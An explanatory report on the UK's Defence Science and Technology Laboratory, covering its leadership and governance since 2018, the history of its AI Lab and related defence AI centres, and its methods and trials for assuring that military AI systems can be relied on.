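# The UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and its AI Lab: who leads them and what AI research they do

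## What is Dstl, and who has led it since 2018?

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the in-house research organisation of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). Most of its staff are scientists, engineers and analysts. They identify poisons, examine the remains of explosives for the police, advise on buying military equipment and develop new weapons, including a high-energy laser called DragonFire. Dstl counts artificial intelligence (AI) among its more than twenty specialisms. In May 2018 it brought its AI work together under the name AI Lab. That work includes research on whether a military AI system will behave acceptably when people rely on it, and on how an enemy could make such a system fail.

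Dstl has had three chief executives since the start of 2018. None of them made a career in AI, and the chief executive has less control over the choice of research than the title suggests.

### Origin, size and legal status

Dstl began on 1 July 2001, when the government was part-privatising its Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), and took over the work that stayed with the state. Dstl (2025) says in its annual report for 2024–25 that some research still has to remain in government because it is sensitive or because collaboration with foreign partners depends on it. The agency traces its origins to the Royal Carriage Works at Woolwich in 1664.

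For its first sixteen years, Dstl was a trading fund, a government body that finances its operations from what its customers pay. On 1 April 2017 it stopped being a trading fund and continued as an executive agency within the defence vote, the money that Parliament grants to the MOD. Dstl still charges customers across the MOD and the rest of government to recover its running costs. The MOD's central planning covers only Dstl's capital budget and exceptional restructuring costs.

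Dstl employed around 4,800 people in the summer of 2026, according to its 25th-anniversary notice, *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*. They work at its headquarters at Porton Down in Wiltshire and at Portsdown Hill in Hampshire. A year earlier, the chair of Dstl's board, Adrian Belton, thanked "more than 5,000 people" in the annual report, so the workforce may have shrunk a little, unless the two figures count different groups. Belton also said that 2023–24 was the first year in which Dstl delivered more than £1 billion of science and technology.

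### What the chief executive decides

An executive agency is a part of a government department that carries out the department's policy and has its own chief executive and accounts. Unlike a company, it is not legally separate from the department. For example, the patents and other intellectual property that Dstl generates belong to the Secretary of State for Defence.

*Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)*, dated 12 March 2025, is the Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s framework document for Dstl. It confers no legal powers, but it is the fullest public account of who has authority over Dstl and on which matters. Its main principle is that different officials should handle the MOD's two roles as Dstl's owner and its principal customer.

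The MOD owns Dstl and acts through its Chief Operating Officer, who is Dstl's "sponsor". The sponsor appoints the chief executive after consulting the chair of Dstl's board and the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser. The sponsor also line-manages the chief executive and holds them to account for safety, efficiency and delivery of the corporate plan, a rolling five-year statement of strategy and targets. The chief executive writes the plan, Dstl's board and the sponsor endorse it, and the Minister for Defence Procurement and Industry approves it.

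The MOD acts as Dstl's customer mainly through the Chief Scientific Adviser, who heads all defence science and sets the direction of research. A head-office team called Defence Science and Technology commissions the main programme, the S&T Portfolio, from Dstl on the adviser's behalf. Other parts of the MOD ask Dstl directly for help with operations, trials and procurement. Dstl also takes orders from other government departments, including the Home Office, and from companies, universities and foreign governments. The head-office team checks that tasks from outside the MOD fit its science strategy.

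A chief executive who wanted Dstl to do more AI research could not simply order it, because the money would have to come from the Chief Scientific Adviser's commissioners or another paying customer. The chief executive does control the institution that carries out the work, above all its workforce, and sets the staff's terms and conditions. Dstl recruits its own specialists, runs its own grading system and has a fellowship scheme that lets leading experts gain promotion without becoming managers. These freedoms are useful when Dstl has to compete with private firms for machine-learning researchers, but the MOD and the Treasury must approve the overall pay settlement, and the Chief Operating Officer can intervene during the year, even on whether Dstl may recruit at all. In 2024–25, while government and MOD recruitment controls were in force, Dstl focused its hiring on priority roles.

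The chief executive is also Dstl's accounting officer, and so is personally responsible for its public money. The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, can summon the accounting officer to give evidence. If Dstl's board or chair is considering a transaction that the chief executive thinks is improper, unethical or of doubtful feasibility, the chief executive must act under the Treasury's rules on public money. Under the Ministry of Defence (MOD) framework, the chief executive has a standing right of access to the responsible minister and sits on the two MOD boards that oversee science and innovation. The chief executive can therefore argue for a field such as AI at a senior level, although someone else decides what to commission.

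### Aitkenhead, Umbers and Hollinshead

Gary Aitkenhead became chief executive on 1 January 2018. Jonathan Lyle, the last permanent chief executive, had left the previous September, and David Marsh had filled in. According to Dstl's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory appoints new Chief Executive* (2017), Aitkenhead had spent his career supplying wireless communications to emergency services, industry and transport. He had held senior commercial posts at Sepura and Motorola Solutions, covering sales, services, operations and product management. Sir David Pepper, then Dstl's chairman, welcomed his experience in research and development and in "organisational transformation". Dstl then had over 3,800 scientists and engineers.

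Dstl had other urgent work during the transformation. In March 2018, a nerve agent attack took place in Salisbury, close to Porton Down. Dstl identified the agent as Novichok within days, and its finding guided both medical treatment and the government's response. The AI Lab opened in May. That year the Home Office also transferred its Centre for Applied Science and Technology to Dstl, which widened the agency's work for the police and security services. In 2020, Dstl scientists modelled the spread of COVID-19 and set up testing and decontamination.

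When Aitkenhead left in April 2021, Dstl (2021) highlighted the Novichok incident and COVID-19 as events of his tenure. Neither its farewell notice nor the announcement of his appointment mentions AI or the AI Lab. Markson (2022) reported in *New Dstl chief exec appointed* that Aitkenhead returned to the private sector as a senior vice president at the data-centre company Equinix, running Europe and the Middle East.

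Doug Umbers, Dstl's Chief Operating Officer since December 2018 (a different job from that of the MOD sponsor with the same title), stepped in as interim chief executive. Dstl's official biography, *Doug Umbers*, describes twenty years in and around defence and security, mostly at companies that sold engineering and technology services. Umbers had sat on the executive boards of VT Group, now part of Babcock, and of the broadcasting infrastructure company Arqiva. As Chief Operating Officer, Umbers ran procurement, buildings, IT, safety and security, which support Dstl's research.

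The interim period lasted ten months, and little about it is public. On taking over, Umbers looked forward to leading "world-class experts to deliver cutting-edge science and technology", but did not name a field. Meanwhile, the MOD was looking for a permanent successor, offering £146,000 a year plus a bonus of up to £17,500. Markson reported that Dstl had by then grown to more than 4,500 staff and a turnover of about £700 million. Umbers returned to being Chief Operating Officer in February 2022.

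Paul Hollinshead, the only one of the three with a background in government science, took over on 14 February 2022. He had started 34 years earlier as a higher scientific officer at the Chemical Defence Establishment at Porton Down, one of Dstl's predecessors. He came to Dstl from the Defence Nuclear Organisation, the part of the MOD that oversees the nuclear deterrent. Dstl's *New chief executive at Defence Science and Technology Laboratory* (2022) gives his post there as "director warhead". In between, according to Dstl's *Dr Paul Hollinshead MBA OBE*, he worked on national strategy in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, was science and innovation director at the Department of Energy and Climate Change, and led research collaboration with the United States on nuclear matters. He had also run procurement for submarines, warheads and green energy.

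The full-scale war in Ukraine began ten days after Hollinshead started, and hundreds of Dstl experts have since worked on British support to Ukraine. In May 2023 Dstl launched a five-year strategy with four themes: new capabilities for the future, faster help to operations, international collaboration, and advice that shapes defence policy. The annual report's summary of the strategy singles out two projects for closer scientific support, directed energy weapons and the Global Combat Air Programme for a new fighter aircraft. It does not list AI among the projects it names.

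In his own statement in the same report, signed on 14 July 2025, Hollinshead expressed pride in Dstl's part in the Strategic Defence Review, the government's reassessment of the armed forces, and wrote that Dstl expertise had shaped around 80% of the papers behind it. He also reported a reorganisation of the agency and changes to its executive team, with Tim Sheldon and Simon Donnan replacing David English and Matt Chinn. The statement does not mention AI. In remarks that Dstl quoted for the anniversary a year later, he listed AI second among the future capabilities that Dstl's people are shaping, between laser weapons and quantum technologies.

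That is little from three chief executives over eight years in which AI became a central subject of defence policy. But appointment notices, farewells and forewords are short and ceremonial, so they are weak evidence of what any of the three decided, or of what they may have told MPs or conference audiences at greater length. The gap also fits the framework document, which makes the Chief Scientific Adviser responsible for the research programme. A chief executive's foreword is naturally about money, staff, safety and reorganisation, so I would be wrong to read the gap as indifference.

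### The National Armaments Director Group

Less than a month after the date of the framework document, ministers reorganised the MOD's leadership. The statement of 1 April 2025 in UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025) divided the department among four leaders: the Permanent Secretary (its senior civil servant), the Chief of the Defence Staff, the Chief of Defence Nuclear and a new National Armaments Director. The National Armaments Director is in charge of equipping the forces and holds the "Invest" budget, one of the reform's three categories of defence spending. Ministers placed Dstl in this director's group, along with the bodies that buy equipment, manage the defence estate and run the MOD's digital systems.

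Andy Start set up the National Armaments Director Group (NAD Group) as its interim director. Rupert Pearce took over in October 2025 after 16 years at the satellite company Inmarsat, nine of them as chief executive, according to the Ministry of Defence. The news service of DSEI, a defence trade exhibition, put Pearce's annual budget at £20 billion. The group was fully established by April 2026. The Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires* describes a single investment budget in place of eight separate procurement budgets.

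Dstl's case for the move was that it would bring the laboratory closer to equipment buyers. Hollinshead wrote in July 2025 that it would help the Ministry of Defence procure the right equipment at the right cost and turn research into usable technology faster. Dstl reorganised itself to match. It remains an executive agency, but the ministry's *National Armaments Director Group* now lists it under National Armaments Innovation, one of the group's nine areas. That area also includes UK Defence Innovation, a new body that finds and funds promising technology.

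The MOD set up the Defence AI Centre to get AI into use. The centre is elsewhere in the group, under the chief digital and information officer, according to the Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*. AI research and AI delivery therefore have separate chains of command below Pearce.

### A Director General above the innovation bodies

On 28 October 2026 the MOD announced that Anthony Reeves would be its first Director General Innovation, leading National Armaments Innovation. EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area* reported that Reeves had won the post in an external competition and was due to start in the autumn. The post is three-star, the civil service equivalent of a lieutenant general, and includes a seat on the executive committee of National Armaments. National Armaments Innovation brings together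 teams from Dstl, UK Defence Innovation, the Defence Investment Unit and the Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre.

Reeves came from the consultancy Deloitte, and had earlier worked for Microsoft, PA Consulting and Detica and served as an infantry officer. "Innovation in Defence must be about mindset before toolset," he said on his appointment. Deloitte's *Tony Reeves*, a staff profile, contains the same contrast and lists its subject's fields as digital defence and AI strategy. It seems very likely that this is the same person. If so, the head of the innovation area has worked as an AI consultant, which none of Dstl's recent chief executives had done.

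The MOD put its funding for science, technology and innovation at £3.7 billion over four years. Reeves oversees £1.6 billion of this, which the MOD has ringfenced for innovation, and "supports" a separate £2.1 billion for core science and technology. The £1.6 billion looks like the budget of UK Defence Innovation, because ministers had told the UK Parliament that it would have a ringfenced £400 million a year, which comes to exactly £1.6 billion over four years. Long-term research of the kind Dstl does would fall more naturally under the £2.1 billion, where Reeves's authority is less clear. The £2.1 billion averages £525 million a year, about half the value of the science and technology that Dstl delivered in 2023–24, so Dstl must also depend on customers outside that budget unless its work has shrunk a great deal.

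EconoTimes reports that the MOD estimates the whole area has about 4,800 experts and scientists, but Dstl gave the same number for its own staff alone a few months earlier. The MOD may have left out support staff or counted only some of Dstl's teams.

Hollinshead was still chief executive at the anniversary in July 2026, and there has been no sign of a successor since. Whether he reports to Reeves is uncertain. Under the framework of March 2025 his line manager was the MOD's Chief Operating Officer, but that framework predates Dstl's move, and its terms call for a review after any major change of governance. The April 2025 reform also cut the directors general under the Permanent Secretary to four, covering strategy and transformation, people, policy and finance, with no mention of a chief operating officer. The obvious replacement would be for Hollinshead to report to Reeves, and Reeves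 to Pearce. An earlier advertisement, Jobsgopublic's *Director General UK Defence Innovation*, was probably for a first version of Reeves's job, reporting directly to the National Armaments Director. It offered £225,000 to £250,000, well above the salary advertised for Dstl's chief executive in 2021. If Reeves has also inherited the sponsor's role, it includes the power to appoint Dstl's next chief executive.

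## What was the AI Lab, who headed it, and what became of it?

The AI Lab brought Dstl's scattered work on artificial intelligence under one public name and one head. It never became a separate institute. Dstl later stopped using the name when describing its AI research, without announcing that the Lab had closed.

### The launch in May 2018

Gavin Williamson, then Defence Secretary, announced the AI Lab on 21 May 2018 while hosting the first joint meeting of the British and American defence innovation boards, which are panels of outside advisers. The Ministry of Defence's *Flagship AI Lab announced as Defence Secretary hosts first meet* describes the Lab as "a single flagship" for AI, machine learning and data science in defence, based at Dstl in Porton Down. It was meant to improve and speed up the use of AI on defence and security problems.

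The Lab's research areas ranged from autonomous vehicles and "intelligent systems" to computer network defence and decision aids for commanders. It would also work on countering fake news and on using information to deter and de-escalate conflicts. The ministry did not say which areas had priority.

Dstl was already delivering more than £20 million of AI-related research, presumably per year, and the ministry expected the sum to "grow significantly". This was not a grant to the new Lab. Dstl's total income was about £650 million two years later, so AI was probably around 3% of its business.

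In July 2021 Dstl told potential suppliers that its AI programme would have about £80 million over four years. That averages £20 million a year, which is no higher than the 2018 figure, but the 2018 figure covered everything related to AI and the £80 million was for one programme. Robotics and autonomous systems had a separate £30–40 million a year, and some of the cyber resilience money was also for machine learning. Total spending on AI therefore probably rose, though it isn't possible to tell from these figures by how much.

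### Budget, staff and building

Dstl wrote on an earlier version of its *AI and data science* page that its "flagship AI Lab links up all AI-related work". The work needed linking because Dstl's specialists in warships, counter-terrorism and sensors were trying out machine learning in their own fields.

The Lab was part of the Cyber & Information Systems Division, one of five divisions at Dstl. Its head, Steven Meers, signed the abstract of a conference talk as "Head of AI Lab & Fellow, Cyber & Information Systems Division" (Meers (2020), in *Challenges around Socio-technical AI Systems in Defence*). In June 2022, Dstl awarded a £7 million contract for AI experiments to the Northern Irish company Kainos and its partners Faculty and Actica. The division's head, Paul Kealey, spoke for Dstl about the award in Defence Online (2022). The £80 million also belonged to the AI programme, although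 the contact address for suppliers was still the AI Lab's mailbox.

The AI Lab's data science experts wrote the first of Dstl's "biscuit books", an introduction to machine learning for colleagues who had to use the technology (Dstl, 2019). The Lab also helped universities organise a workshop on responsible teamwork between people and machines, according to the University of Southampton's *Responsible Human-Machine Teaming Workshop* (2019). It held AI Fest, Dstl's annual AI conference, and Dstl counted more than 1,700 attendees from 35 partner nations at an online edition.

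The Lab was most likely a core team inside the Cyber and Information Systems Division, with a leader whose remit extended across the rest of Dstl. The evidence does not point to a separate organisation. Dstl does not seem to have published a budget or headcount for the Lab, and the only location it gave was Porton Down, its own headquarters.

### Steven Meers

Meers joined Dstl after a doctorate at the University of Southampton. In Wavell Room's *A Soldier, a Sailor and a Scientist*, a podcast for a military audience, he recalled answering an advertisement for a job in sonar analysis he had found in a magazine in the university common room. On his first day in the secure office, he met one of his PhD supervisors and learned that the man worked there on Fridays. Meers first worked on submarine sonar, then on data from satellites and battlefield sensors, and then on AI.

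The launch notice did not name a head, and it is unclear who ran the Lab in its first eleven months. Meers had the title by April 2019, when Dstl quoted him in an invitation to that year's AI Fest. He still had it on 26 May 2021, when he discussed human-centred AI and autonomous systems online with the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall (University of Southampton, *WSI & TAS DTN Seminar*, 2021). The university's notice of the event, *Professor Steven Meers, Dstl, in conversation with Professor Dame Wendy Hall*, describes his job as developing and carrying out a strategy for AI and data science across all of Dstl.

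By July 2022 Steve Meers's title was Technical Strategy Lead for AI & Data Science, but his work had changed less than his title. In May that year he still described his job as pulling together Dstl's AI research. DSEI's *Professor Steve Meers*, a speaker profile for the trade exhibition in September 2025, lists him as a Dstl Fellow, technical strategy leader for AI and data science, and head of research and experimentation at the Defence AI Centre. Nobody else has been publicly named as Head of the AI Lab.

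### Meers on AI in defence

Meers's recurring worry is the gap between a good demonstration and a system in everyday use. His slides for the 2020 talk describe an "AI paradox" in which pilot projects are "deceptively easy" to launch but "fiendishly hard" to deliver across a large organisation. One of his examples was software that learns to forecast readings from more than 4,500 sensors on a Type 45 destroyer and flags anomalies, which may mean a failing sensor or a worn part. It was running on one ship, HMS Defender, which is an achievement but still far from fleet-wide use.

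His remedy was a list of nine "AI building blocks" that a project needs:

- data, algorithms, a computing platform, and integration with other systems and with users;
- expertise, and an "enterprise" able to buy the system, write doctrine for it and support it in service;
- consent (law, ethics, policy and public opinion), confidence (safety, assurance and explainability) and advantage (a benefit to users that justifies the cost).

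Dstl was using the list with scientists, policy makers and military desk officers. In 2020 Meers was still asking outsiders to validate it, so it is better read as organised practical experience than as a tested theory of why projects fail.

He also tried to move public discussion away from autonomous weapons. In May 2022, speaking in a personal capacity, he told Riley in *Trusting AI With Defence* that the government had no intention of developing systems that could take a life "without appropriate human oversight". He thought logistics, command, intelligence and office work deserved as much attention. In his view, a commander who takes advice from an AI system must remain accountable for the decision, and so must be able to understand the advice.

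Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, took up that point later in the programme. He argued that the rules that restrain conduct in war depend on human agency, and that a person can remain formally "in the loop" while having much less say over what happens. Meers's principle covers who should answer for a decision, but it does not guarantee that this person had the time or the understanding to make one. Meers listed explainability among the problems still to solve.

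He also told Riley that engineering for trust was "more of an art than a science" and largely a matter of trial and error. Commanders have to trust a system's advice, safety authorities have to certify software whose behaviour can change as it learns, and the public has to accept the result. Military data were also scarce. Civilian developers can find thousands of pictures of most things on the web, but Dstl may have only a few examples of what it needs to recognise.

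That shortage can also make bias harder to measure. He told Wavell Room that every data set carries some bias, as every person does, but that a machine's bias can at least be measured: "If I can measure it, I can fix it". He gave the example of facial recognition, where testers can count how often a system fails for people of different origins. But they can do this only if they suspect the bias and have enough test cases from each group, and Dstl will often lack test cases where it has little training data.

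In the same interview, which dates from the months after June 2022, Meers divided AI into three kinds: narrow systems, each good at a single task; "broad AI", which carries what it has learned from one field to another; and general intelligence, which can do any intellectual task that a person can. Nearly all AI in use was narrow, such as Spotter, a Dstl system at RAF Wyton that picks out objects in satellite images so that analysts know which to examine first. He thought that even broad AI was a long way off and that the armed forces should add AI gradually over ten or fifteen years. Broad AI came sooner than he expected, and by early 2025 Dstl had piloted secure access to large language models, which handle many kinds of task, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Eagle (2025), in *Dstl*).

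He said he worried first about a "race to the bottom" between countries, especially in misinformation, and then about the AI paradox and the difficulty of recruiting people whom industry could pay far more.

### Ajay Chakravarthy

The other senior figure on record is Ajay Chakravarthy, who was the Lab's Chief Scientist. He took a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of Sheffield, studying how to represent meaning in a form computers can use, and then did research at the University of Southampton. At the AI Lab he ran mixed teams of AI developers, data scientists and human factors specialists, according to AI Magazine's *Ajay Chakravarthy*.

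It is uncertain when he held this post. St George's House's *AI & Defence* (2025), a set of biographies for a conference, lists it without dates, along with his time as chief scientific and technology officer for Counter Terrorism Policing. He later became a director at BDUK, the government's broadband agency, and by October 2025 was head of AI at the defence company Thales UK. In June 2026 he joined a network of 71 experts who advise the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Thales' *UK*.

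He has made fewer public remarks than Meers, but the two agree on the main difficulty. He told AI Magazine (2026) that taking a proof of concept to the front line is "a completely different process". He also favours giving universities a problem without specifying the solution. One academic team, asked about protecting buildings from blast, found that a common British bush growing along the walls gave 40% protection, an answer that he pointed out involved no AI.

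### The new centres of 2022

In 2018 the Ministry of Defence wanted a single flagship for AI, but its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 stated that "There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence." Under the strategy, a head-office unit would set policy, and the new Defence AI Centre would be the focal point for AI research and technical questions.

The 2021 Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy established the Defence AI Centre, which was operating by the end of July 2022 under Air Commodore David Rowland, according to Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022). Three bodies led it jointly: Defence Digital, which ran the MOD's IT; the Future Capability Group of the procurement organisation, Defence Equipment & Support; and Dstl. According to the centre's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre* page, Dstl's contribution comes from the Cyber and Information Systems Division,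 where the AI Lab had been. Meers, who led that contribution, said the centre was meant to share good practice and solve common problems once for everybody, not to gather all defence AI work in one building.

This was close to the AI Lab's old job, on a larger scale. The Lab connected AI work within Dstl, while the centre connected it across the whole MOD, which had over 400 AI-related projects and programmes by April 2025, according to Lord Coaker's (2025) ministerial answer, *Defence*. In August 2026 the MOD described Taskforce RAID, a new team meant to bring quick benefits to forces on the ground, as a complement to the centre. Both come under Dan Rodenhurst, the new chief digital and information officer. Markson (2026) reported his appointment that month in *New MoD chief digital and information officer named*.

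Dstl also placed research in universities. In July 2022 it launched the AI Research Centre for Defence with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. Funding came through the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) lists the centre's subjects, including war gaming, ethics, the limits of AI models and training machines without vast amounts of data. The last of these addresses the data shortage Meers had complained of. The centre was to begin with five to eight new academic posts.

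The Defence Data Research Centre, a consortium led by the University of Exeter, had started a month earlier. It won the work in a competition under Serapis, one of Dstl's purchasing frameworks, according to Defence Online. Its task is to make defence data usable for AI. Glen Hart, a senior Dstl scientist, called it an addition to its larger partner, the Defence AI Centre.

Dstl opened an AI and data science unit in Newcastle in 2022, at the National Innovation Centre for Data. Most of Dstl is in the south of England, so the unit gave it a second place to recruit.

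### How the name disappeared

Dstl's AI page now describes a "flagship AI science and technology programme" where it once described a flagship AI Lab. A copy of the page stored in June 2024, about two years after Meers had changed titles, still has the old wording. The programme has also taken on the Lab's connecting role by building "communities of practice" across Dstl's other specialisms, alongside its defence-specific research. The page's change log has entries for new videos and case studies but none about the Lab.

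The new wording is good evidence that Dstl no longer presents its AI work under the Lab's name, but the people and projects could have carried on exactly as before. There is no known public statement that Dstl closed the Lab, renamed it or merged it into something else. Dstl was already using both terms in 2021, so the programme is not simply the Lab under a new title. Eagle told Parliament in February 2025 that Dstl had delivered the final year of a four-year AI programme, almost certainly the £80 million one. The "flagship programme" on the page is therefore either that programme, in which case the page is out of date, or a successor.

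The AI Lab's staff may now be in a group that Dstl describes in a job advertisement archived in December 2025. The group specialises in "Artificial Intelligence and Data Systems" and works at Porton Down and Newcastle. Its portfolio includes AI research and experiments, geospatial science and data engineering. If the group grew out of the AI Lab, the Lab has become an ordinary part of Dstl's structure and gained a second site.

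## How does Dstl test whether military AI can be relied on?

Dstl tries out military AI in laboratories and on exercises, but good results there do not prove that a commander can rely on it in a war. AI assurance is the work of gathering evidence that the results would hold in actual use and judging whether that evidence is good enough. The best public guide to Dstl's approach is its biscuit book *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, last updated in December 2021.

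### Assurance and trustworthy autonomy

In the book, Dstl describes assurance as "a compelling case for the trustworthiness" of a system or algorithm, which falls short of a guarantee. The evidence covers how developers built the system and how the finished product behaves in tests. It should also include the results of trying to make the system fail. Dstl advises that if those attempts find nothing wrong, the testers probably haven't looked hard enough.

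An autonomous system chooses its own course of action, while an automated one only carries out preprogrammed responses. Trustworthy autonomy means machines that act without step-by-step human control and whose limits people know well enough to judge when to rely on them. People can trust a system too much and use it while it is still unsafe, or trust it too little and not use it when it would be useful.

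### Why learned software is harder to test

Engineers who write conventional software start with what the system should do and break it down into small, precise requirements. They write code for each requirement and can trace every test back to the purpose it serves. In machine learning, training examples take the place of many of those requirements. A developer who wants software to recognise tanks supplies thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing down what makes something a tank.

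This makes the software hard to test. Testers have no written rule to check it against, and they cannot easily generate new test cases automatically because a person usually has to decide the right answer for each one. When a test fails, it can be hard to know what to change. A high score on one set of pictures is also little help in predicting when and how the software will fail on others. Autonomy makes testing harder still, because its value lies in coping with situations that nobody anticipated, which testers cannot list.

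Dstl suggests sorting the possible inputs before deciding what to test. The input domain is everything the software can accept, most of it nonsense. The operational domain is the subset of inputs that can be expected in use. It includes inputs from broken equipment, such as a faulty camera, and from an enemy trying to deceive the system. Tests need more than a mathematically even spread. For example, a team testing a camera system may also need roughly equal numbers of images from each kind of weather.

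### Building the case

The biscuit book works outwards from the requirements, through the computing hardware, the data and the algorithm, to the complete system and the other systems around it. It does not set a fixed sequence of steps. Law, ethics and the possibility of attack matter at every level.

Requirements come first because nobody can show that a system behaves as intended without knowing what it is meant to do. Requirements for AI are often vague, so Dstl suggests concentrating on safety and on what the system must never do, since a short list of forbidden behaviours is easier to test than a full description of good ones.

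An algorithm's reliability depends partly on the hardware it runs on. Developers often train an algorithm on large computers and then run it on a smaller one in a vehicle. The smaller computer may store numbers less precisely. It may also be slower, so a correct decision to turn could come too late to avoid a collision. Tests give confidence only in a particular combination of hardware, algorithm and data, so a change to any of them requires new tests.

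The team has to check that the data is labelled correctly, for instance by having several people label the same images. It must also keep the test data separate from the training data, so that the software is tested on examples it hasn't seen. When training the algorithm, the team has to decide which mistakes matter most. Mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign is much worse than most errors, so the training should penalise it more heavily. Developers who aim for the highest possible score on one test set risk producing an algorithm that does worse on new data.

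Dstl's most practical advice is about how engineers integrate the algorithm into a larger system. They can add a simple conventional program that checks the AI's output and replaces a bad output with a safe default. They can also run several algorithms side by side and compare the answers, although this helps less if all of them were trained on the same flawed data. If the conventional program is reliable, the AI needs less assurance, but it still needs some, because frequent bad outputs could, for example, make a vehicle stop too often to be useful.

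For the whole system, the team describes where it will operate and what "safe" means there. For example, a stationary vehicle is safe in a parking space but not on a level crossing. Bystanders and operators count as part of the environment, and operators should not need superhuman reactions to keep the system safe. Autonomous systems that each work well alone may still cause trouble when they meet, and Dstl admits there are no good answers yet on whose system should then change.

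Finally, the team has to argue that this evidence is enough. How much assurance a given risk deserves is, in Dstl's words, "as yet, an unanswered question". The amount should rise with the likelihood and consequences of failure, and with how many copies of the system are in use and for how long. Dstl also paid the consultancy Adelard for templates for such arguments, set out in the 135-page *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). The team has to keep reviewing its argument after the system enters service, because environments, systems and algorithms all change.

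### What 300 successful trials would prove

In a hypothetical trial, a team tests a detection system 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, if none of them fail. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

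Even the 1% figure holds only for conditions like those of the test. If all 300 trials were run on dry summer days on Salisbury Plain, they give almost no evidence of how the system performs in snow. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 consecutive frames from one video are closer to a single trial. If the engineers retrain the software afterwards, the count strictly starts again. An enemy will also search for inputs on which the system fails, so an average failure rate does not show how it will behave under attack.

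The armed forces need simulation because no navy can fire 3,000 live missiles at its own ships to test software. But the team then needs evidence that the simulation resembles reality, which is a second assurance problem.

### Trials with the armed forces

Three trials show how Dstl tests AI outside the laboratory. The public accounts describe what happened and how participants felt about it, but none includes performance measurements.

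The best-documented test took place during Formidable Shield, a three-week NATO missile-defence exercise off Scotland and Norway that ended in early June 2021. Dstl led the work, and two companies supplied the software. Roke's Startle monitors the display of everything flying near the ship and alerts the crew to possible threats. CGI's Sycoiea ranks the threats and recommends a weapon against each, for one ship or a group of ships, according to Janes' *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21'*. The crews of the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster used both systems against live supersonic missiles. Dstl called the trial the culmination of almost ten years of research.

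A sailor on Lancaster reported identifying threats "more quickly than usual", according to the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021). The article also describes the software as helping crews to identify missiles and choose weapons faster than the most experienced operator could, but it gives no timings and no counts of false alarms, missed missiles or bad recommendations. The sailor's remark is evidence that at least one user liked the system, but it is weak evidence that the ship was safer without a comparison between crews who had the software and crews who didn't.

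The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* also overstated what was new. Its title is hard to reconcile with Roke's statement that Startle had already been through a sea trial with the Royal Navy. Lancaster's weapon engineer officer claimed more narrowly that this was the first test against live missiles, which is probably correct.

In the second trial, soldiers from the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a planning aid for the Army during Exercise Spring Storm. This was probably in Estonia in 2021, but Dstl doesn't give the place or date. The software combines information about the surroundings and terrain so that staff can compare possible courses of action more quickly. Dstl employees studied how the soldiers used it and what made them trust it, but Dstl's description of the trial includes no findings.

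The third was a joint project with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The two countries signed an agreement on autonomy and AI in December 2020 and first demonstrated shared data and algorithms on 18 October 2021, Defence Online reported. The project produced an "AI toolbox", a collection of algorithms that soldiers could choose from, with the means to retrain the algorithms near the battlefield.

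In November 2022 a team of 30 British and American specialists took the toolbox to Project Convergence, a large US Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *US, UK partnership demonstrates artificial intelligence technology* describes how they collected data from uncrewed ground and air vehicles and used it to retrain algorithms on computers in the field. To help users choose, the team wrote "model cards" listing each algorithm's strengths and weaknesses. In December some of the team went on to Salisbury Plain, where they loaded algorithms onto a swarm of British drones, retrained a model at the ground station and updated it while the drones were flying, which was a first for the UK.

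Updating a drone's AI in flight makes assurance harder. By the biscuit book's reasoning, a retrained algorithm needs new tests, and a team in the middle of a mission has little time for them. The toolbox did include a test and evaluation process, which the laboratory credits with making the AI "robust and trusted". However, the laboratory has not made public what the process measured or what score an algorithm had to reach before a drone could use it.

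### SAPIENT, a standard for sensors

Dstl has published more on connecting AI systems than on how well they perform. SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology) is a set of rules that lets sensors and AI algorithms from different makers exchange information. For example, a radar from one company and a camera from another could report the same approaching drone in a common format, and a third company's software could combine the reports. The British Standards Institution published SAPIENT as BSI Flex 335.

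NATO countries have evaluated SAPIENT in multinational trials, and Dstl says that the MOD and industry have adopted it. Its current uses include defence against drones. A common standard makes it easier to replace a weak component and to test rival products in the same network, but it does not ensure that detections are correct. A sensor that mistakes a bird for a drone can still report the mistake in valid SAPIENT format, so each component needs its own assurance case, as does the network.

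### The five principles and JSP 936

The MOD's rules tell its staff what this evidence must show. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set five ethical principles for AI:

- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. Those people include the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: identifiable people must answer for what the system does, and there must be a clear means of human control.
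- Understanding: the people who deal with the system must understand it, and its outputs, well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must look for unexpected biases and harms and reduce the risk of them.
- Reliability: the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Dstl says it follows these principles in its own work, and it helped write the MOD's internal guidance on applying them. Its research relates most directly to the principles of understanding, through the model cards and the study of soldiers' trust, and reliability, through the assurance methods. Dstl also collaborated on an online tool meant to get project teams discussing all five principles.

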